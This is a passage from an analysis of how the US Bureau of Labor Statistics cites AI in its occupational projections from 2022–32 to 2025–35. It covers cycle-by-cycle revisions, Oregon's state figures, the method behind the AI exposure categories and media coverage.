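| Share of jobs falls | 39 | 30 |
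| Share of jobs rises | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 49 | 38 |

BLS gave AI as a reason for a rising share in only eight entries, covering six occupations. It also mentioned AI when explaining increases for medical records specialists and information security analysts, but only as something that would limit an increase with other causes.

In 29 of the 39 entries with a falling share, BLS classified AI's effect as a productivity change, meaning that each worker gets more done. In the other ten, it expected AI to do work in place of people. Those ten include entries for data entry keyers, for radio announcers whose stations switch to AI-generated voices, and for fashion models whom clothing retailers replace with AI-generated ones.

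Rieley and Colato give projections for 17 of the 30 occupations with a falling share. BLS projected growth in 11 of them and decline in 6. Together the 17 had about 8.5 million jobs in 2024 and were projected to gain about 58,000, or 0.7 percent. If they grew as fast as total employment, they would gain about 262,000. Rieley and Colato chose most of the 17 as examples of AI's effects, so they are not a random sample. The other 13 may do worse. They include data entry keyers, an occupation that was shrinking long before generative AI.

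A count of words also misses AI under other names. BLS wrote of "machine learning" for credit analysts, "chatbots" for computer support specialists and "robo-advisors" for financial advisors. Its wording differs even for the same occupation:

| Occupation | Reason that BLS recorded for all or some industries | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claims adjusters | Software and AI automate much of the work | Names AI |
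| Paralegals | Technology, including AI, automates research and document preparation | Names AI |
| Computer programmers | Automation makes some tasks more efficient | Only automation |
| Procurement clerks | Purchasing becomes more automated | Only automation |
| Customer service representatives | Computers get better at processing speech and language | Neither |
| Data scientists | Businesses collect more data to analyze | Neither |

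Rieley and Colato do connect procurement clerks, customer service representatives and data scientists to AI. As quoted in Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine for call centers, the OOH profile of customer service representatives instead attributes the decline to automation ("their tasks continue to be automated") and mentions self-service systems and social media. A reader could therefore find the same 153,700 lost jobs attributed to AI, automation or speech processing, depending on the BLS page. The number of occupations that BLS connects to AI also depends on the source, and 38 is probably too low.

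### Large losses with other causes

BLS projected that cashiers would lose more jobs than any other occupation, about 314,000, or 9.9 percent. That is twice the loss projected for customer service representatives. Rieley and Colato attribute the loss mainly to self-checkout, which lets one cashier watch several machines while customers scan and bag their own shopping. Online shopping also reduces the need for cashiers. AI is not among the reasons. Of the 20 entries for cashiers in the table of utilization factors, 15 mention self-checkout and none mention AI.

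Cashiers are also losing work because electric cars don't need gasoline. About three-quarters of the jobs that BLS expected retail to lose are at gas stations, where many employees are cashiers. Some of those cashier jobs would disappear even if no store installed another self-checkout machine.

For other occupations, BLS cited AI as one of several causes. It projected a 5.5 percent decline in employment for broadcast announcers and radio DJs, the same as for customer service representatives. Stations had already merged or stopped using DJs, and BLS expected AI-generated voices to further reduce the need for these workers.

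### How Oregon used the explanations

According to Cunningham, Oregon's employment agency applied the BLS adjustments for detailed occupations within each industry to its own 2024–34 state projections. It also adopted the BLS assumption that technology changes employment gradually. Because Oregon's industries differ from the nation's, the same adjustments can lead to quite different results.

| Occupation | United States | Oregon |
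|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +3.1% | +6.4% |
| Data scientists | +33.5% | +32.5% |
| Software developers | +15.8% | +14.1% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.5% | −5.7% |
| Tutors | +0.6% | +9.7% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.9% | +2.5% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +0.2% | −2.6% |
| Insurance sales agents | +3.7% | −1.2% |

The last three occupations change direction between the national and Oregon projections. Cunningham says software that can recognize and transcribe speech will make employment of transcriptionists grow more slowly than average, while BLS gives the same reason for a decline. The difference is probably because healthcare support occupations are growing faster in Oregon than nationally. Even so, Oregon expects to have only 18 more transcriptionists in 2034 than in 2024. Paralegals do worse in Oregon, where legal occupations as a whole are growing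 by 1.0 percent, compared with 2.7 percent nationally. For tutors, Cunningham expects demand from growth in private education to outweigh the effect of digital tutoring.

A student in Oregon is better off using the state's figures, because they reflect local demand. But any mistake BLS makes about AI also affects the state's figures. If BLS has underestimated how quickly AI will reduce the need for customer service representatives, Oregon's figure is too high for the same reason. The close agreement between the two projections is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

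Cunningham also draws a stronger conclusion than BLS about architects and engineers. BLS had judged that their expertise, and the regulations they work under, made it uncertain how much AI would affect their employment. Cunningham writes that "for this reason" Oregon expects demand in their industry to remain strong, with growth of 22 percent, but uncertainty about AI's effect isn't evidence that the effect will be small.

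## How the account of AI changed from the 2022–32 to the 2025–35 projections

BLS published its 2024–34 projections almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Over that period and the following year, BLS increasingly used AI to explain which jobs would grow and which would shrink. The projected numbers also changed, but often not in the direction one would expect from the new explanations.

### The wording of the four releases

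The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections — 2022–2032*, released in September 2023, does not mention AI. BLS attributed the fast growth of computer occupations to cyberattacks and the growing volume of data, and its technical note referred only to "new technologies". A month later, in a longer article on the same projections, BLS described AI as a source of demand for workers. It expected companies that adopted AI and robotics to need people to build the software, and AI to need advanced semiconductors. It also expected AI to create work for computer and information research scientists, whose number it projected to grow by 22.7 percent.

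The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) changed its account of AI in August 2024. In *Employment Projections — 2023–2033* (2024), it expected AI to support computer jobs and contribute to the decline of office jobs. BLS extended both parts of this account in *Employment Projections — 2024−2034* (2025) and again in August 2026.

| Jobs | Causes given in September 2023 | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
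|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | Data, cyberattacks | AI, data, upgraded services, cyberattacks | AI, data, cyberattacks | AI and other digital tools |
| Office and administrative support | None | Automated systems, including AI | Automated systems, including AI | Automation tools, including AI |
| Sales | Online shopping | E-commerce, "advances in technology" | E-commerce, AI | E-commerce, AI |
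| Power generation | Cheaper renewables, policy, technology | Electric vehicles, data centers, renewables | AI, electric vehicles, data centers | AI, data centers |
| Arts and media | None | None | None | Generative AI |

Some of these changes relabeled growth that BLS already expected. In 2024 it expected demand for "information technology products and services" to create jobs in professional services and information. A year later, its list of what would be in demand began with AI-based systems, and by 2026 the list no longer included data processing and software. But BLS projected 926,700 new jobs in professional, scientific and technical services for 2025–35, slightly fewer than the 960,400 it had projected for 2022–32 in a release that did not mention AI.

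Electricity is different because BLS's projections changed along with its explanation. BLS projected that utilities would lose 14,400 jobs in 2022–32, then that they would gain 28,700 in 2024–34 and 58,800 in 2025–35. The latest figure is growth of 9.8 percent, the fastest of any sector. Projected growth in data processing and web hosting also rose, from 14.0 percent in 2022–32 to 25.1 percent in 2025–35, and BLS attributed the later figure to faster adoption of AI. AI may not explain all of the change in utilities, though. The decline projected for 2022–32 was mostly due to the closure of fossil-fuel plants, so part of the change could come from a different view of how fast those plants will close.

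In the 2026 release, BLS also extended its discussion of AI to the arts, design and media, writing that generative AI "may limit demand for some jobs". It had already lowered its projected growth for special effects artists and animators from 8.2 percent in 2022–32 to 1.6 percent in 2024–34.

BLS rewrote the technical note only once in this period, in 2024. The 2023 note described the projections as "an overview of expected changes in the economy" and stated that the historical record supported BLS's assumption of gradual technological change. In 2024 BLS called the projections "a potential scenario" instead, and added its argument about productivity and a warning that its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than before. In 2025 it added little more than a reference to its AI case studies, and in 2026 it changed almost nothing. The sentence about AI developing rapidly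 and its effects being very uncertain is the same in all three notes.

### The numbers cycle by cycle

| Projected change in jobs | 2022–32 | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +2.8% | +4.0% | +3.1% | +3.5% |
| Computer and mathematical | +15.2% | +12.9% | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| Office and administrative support | −6.2% | −3.5% | −3.9% | −4.0% |
| Software developers | +25.7% | +17.9% | +15.8% | +10.2% |
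| *Computer group's lead over all occupations, in points* | 12.4 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| *Office group's lag behind all occupations, in points* | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The last two rows adjust for differences in the overall growth BLS projected in each cycle. BLS projected the steepest decline in office work in 2023, even though it had not yet mentioned AI in a release. The computer group has lost more than two-thirds of its lead, although BLS consistently describes it as benefiting from AI.

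The developer figure for 2025–35 comes from *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a profile in the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. In the profile, BLS expects strong demand for developers because of software for AI, robotics and connected devices. In the 2024–34 utilization factors, it had mentioned AI only for developers in scientific research and development. BLS therefore gave AI more prominence as a reason for developers' growth in the same year that it cut its projection of that growth by more than a third.

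### Why the shifts are not AI effects

BLS says in its *Projections Archive* that cycles are hard to compare because it changes its methods and how it classifies industries and occupations, and because each cycle reflects history up to the time of publication. Differences between the cycles in the table therefore may not show BLS gradually discovering what AI does to jobs.

The last of these has a large effect here, because each cycle starts from a new base year. BLS projected total employment of 169.1 million for 2032, but employment had already reached 170.0 million by 2024, so the later projections could hardly have continued on the same path.

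The projected decline in office jobs looks milder in 2024–34 than in 2022–32 mostly because it starts from a lower base. In the earlier cycle, BLS projected a fall from 19.9 million jobs in 2022 to 18.7 million in 2032. By 2024 the number was already down to 19.3 million, so almost half of the projected ten-year loss had occurred in two years. BLS then projected 18.6 million jobs for 2034, which would be 6.7 percent below the 2022 level. The 2025–35 projections show a loss of 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, which implies about 18 million office jobs in 2035. This is roughly half a million fewer than BLS had projected for 2034, although the projected percentage decline barely changed from the 2024–34 cycle.

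BLS lowered its projected number of software developers in each set of projections after 2022–32, even though each target year was a year later. It projected 2,004,900 developers in 2032, 1,995,700 in 2033, 1,961,400 in 2034 and 1,892,600 in 2035.

AI could be part of the reason, since it lets each developer write more code. But hiring had already slowed. The number of developers rose by 97,600 between the base years 2022 and 2023, and by only 1,700 the following year. BLS extends past trends, so such a slowdown can lower the projection whether it came from AI, the end of the pandemic hiring boom or something else.

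In its August 2026 fact sheet, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) writes that its research covered language models, image and video generation, and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It says the resulting changes are concentrated in computer, arts and media, business, sales and office occupations, and in legal services, so the research probably affected the computer projections. But BLS adds that not all the changes were new, and that in some cases it had adjusted or removed older factors. It does not give the direction or size of the changes.

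A change in BLS's explanation does not necessarily account for a change in its projections. The outlook for sales occupations improved after BLS began to cite AI as a cause of job losses, with projected declines of 2.6 percent in 2022–32, 2.0 percent in 2024–34 and 1.4 percent in 2025–35. Over the same cycles, the projected loss of retail jobs shrank from 529,100 to 181,900 and then to 27,500. The better outlook for retail probably outweighed any effect BLS expected AI to have on sales jobs.

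### Judgments that BLS revised

The case studies by Machovec and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they give the reasoning behind particular numbers. They were published in February 2025 but record what BLS concluded from the information available in June 2024, when it was finishing the 2023–33 projections. BLS published new projections for the same occupations six months after the case studies came out.

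| Occupation | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | Gap from all occupations, 2023–33 (points) | Gap, 2024–34 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | −5.5% | −9.0 | −8.6 |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.7% | −4.9% | −8.7 | −8.0 |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | −5.1% | −8.4 | −8.2 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | +0.2% | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Software developers | +17.9% | +15.8% | +13.9 | +12.7 |
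| Personal financial advisors | +17.1% | +9.6% | +13.1 | +6.5 |
| Database administrators | +8.2% | −0.6% | +4.2 | −3.7 |

BLS expected AI to hold back the first four occupations. Its projections for all four fell, but they hardly changed relative to the projection for the whole economy, which also fell. The projections therefore don't show that BLS became more pessimistic about AI's effect on these jobs in the intervening year.

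The big revisions were to occupations that BLS had expected to grow. It cut the projected growth of personal financial advisors by almost half but gave the same account of robo-advisors in both cycles, so AI is a poor explanation for that revision.

BLS reversed its view of only one occupation, database administrators, who keep databases running and secure. Machovec and colleagues had noted that AI tools could generate code and take over other parts of the job, and that more than half of the respondents to a 2024 industry survey were using AI to make database work more productive or considering it. But companies need well-organized data before they can use AI, and BLS staff had often heard from researchers that poor data infrastructure was the biggest obstacle. Machovec and colleagues had therefore concluded that demand for database administrators would outweigh the gains in productivity,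 and that AI would probably add to that demand.

The projections a year later no longer showed growth for database administrators. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends 15-1242.00*, a page on a career information site that carries the BLS figures, lists 78,000 in 2024 and a projected 77,500 in 2034. In its 2024–34 table of utilization factors, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered their share of jobs in all industries because their tasks were "increasingly automated and consolidated into other roles". The bureau didn't say whether the automation involved AI.

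In its 2025–35 handbook profile, *Database Administrators and Architects*, BLS now attributes the flat outlook for administrators to cloud computing, which lets fewer of them serve more companies, and to the expectation that some will move into other roles. BLS still makes the argument about data infrastructure, but now applies it to database architects, who design the databases. It expects companies that adopt AI to need architects, and projects 9 percent growth.

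New employment data may have prompted the reversal as much as new research did. The 2023–33 projections expected the number of database administrators to rise from 80,500 in 2023 to 87,100 by 2033, but it fell to 78,000 in 2024 and 75,000 in 2025. Research on AI had suggested both job gains and job losses from the start, and falling employment would have been a good reason to give more weight to automation.

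### The AI exposure categories

In August 2026 BLS began publishing a separate measure of AI exposure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which rates the exposure of each of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. The categories supplement the projections and are not an estimate of how AI will change employment.

BLS combines five outside sources, three of which estimate what AI could do in theory. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues had experts and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could cut the time needed for a task by at least half. Eisfeldt and colleagues asked an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same kind of question.

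The other two sources use records of what people do with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory, of the AI company Anthropic, matched work-related use of the company's model Claude to job tasks. They gave more weight to tasks people hand over to Claude than to tasks people do with its help. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched conversations with the company's assistant Copilot to work activities and accounted for how often the AI succeeded.

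BLS turns these sources into categories in four steps:

1. It converts each source's scores into percentile ranks. An occupation's rank is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score, so a rank of 0.80 means that 80 percent scored lower. Eloundou and colleagues published six measures, which BLS first reduces to one by taking the median of their ranks.
2. It fills the gaps. Five sources and 831 occupations make 4,155 combinations, of which 211 had no score. BLS estimates the missing ranks from the other sources and from the occupation's major group.
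3. It calculates two medians for each occupation, one for theoretical exposure and one for observed exposure.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the occupations into four groups according to their two medians.

Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90 and observed ranks of 0.40 and 0.80. Its theoretical median is 0.85 and its observed median is 0.60, and the algorithm groups it with occupations that have similar pairs of medians. One unusual theoretical rank makes little difference, because the median of three numbers is the middle one. But the median of two numbers is their average, so one unusual result from the Claude or Copilot data counts for half of the observed score.

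The five sources are also not fully independent, which limits their value as a cross-check. The Anthropic measure counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that AI could speed up, so an error in their ratings can affect two of the five sources. Eisfeldt and colleagues produced their own ratings but used the framework that Eloundou and colleagues designed, so any weakness in that framework affects both sets of ratings.

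The ratings are also old. BLS notes that the theoretical sources describe AI as it was no later than mid-2023, three years before the categories came out. The filter in the Anthropic measure carries that limit over into the observed data, so a task that seemed out of reach in 2023 wouldn't count even if people were using Claude for it every day. Most of the sources also leave out image and video generation, which makes them a weak guide to the arts and media jobs that BLS singled out in the release published the same day.

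BLS lists several other limits. The usage data may overrepresent early adopters. All five sources treat a job as a collection of separate tasks or abilities and ignore cases where one task that AI can't do holds up the rest. The categories don't separate automation from assistance and are not forecasts of employment, wages, productivity or adoption.

The categories are also purely relative. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the ranks would stay the same, and there would still be a "very high" group even if AI were of little use to anyone. The categories can help a student compare two careers, but they can't show whether AI's overall effect is large or small. They also don't provide the data BLS would need to project uneven productivity gains across industries. BLS still wrote in the 2025–35 technical note that it had no such data.

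### How the coverage treated AI

The September 2023 release contained no statement about AI for reporters to pass on. One summary of it, written for people considering a career change, began with healthcare and the aging population.

Three years later, Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* and FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* still put healthcare first. Axios correctly connected slow overall growth with demographics, and noted that other reports had pointed to lower immigration. It contrasted the projections with "all the talk of an AI job apocalypse" and called them "more nuanced". As evidence of the positive side, it cited the 926,700 new jobs projected in professional services, which AI would help create. Readers would have learned more from a comparison with earlier projections, because BLS had expected at least as many new jobs in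 that sector before it gave AI as a reason. Axios also wrote that AI and automation would contribute to job losses in manufacturing, though BLS had cited automated machinery and processes there without mentioning AI.

The technology site TechInformed focused on the exposure categories and covered them well. It reported that 206 occupations were in the "very high" group and explained that this didn't mean the jobs would disappear. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in that group, but BLS projected that employment would fall by 5 percent for the representatives and grow by nearly 4 percent for the developers.

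TechInformed also checked the reasons BLS gave for some of the steepest declines. BLS projected that the number of telephone operators would fall by nearly 28 percent because companies are switching to automated phone systems. It also projected a 26 percent decline for data entry keyers, which it attributed to AI, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text.
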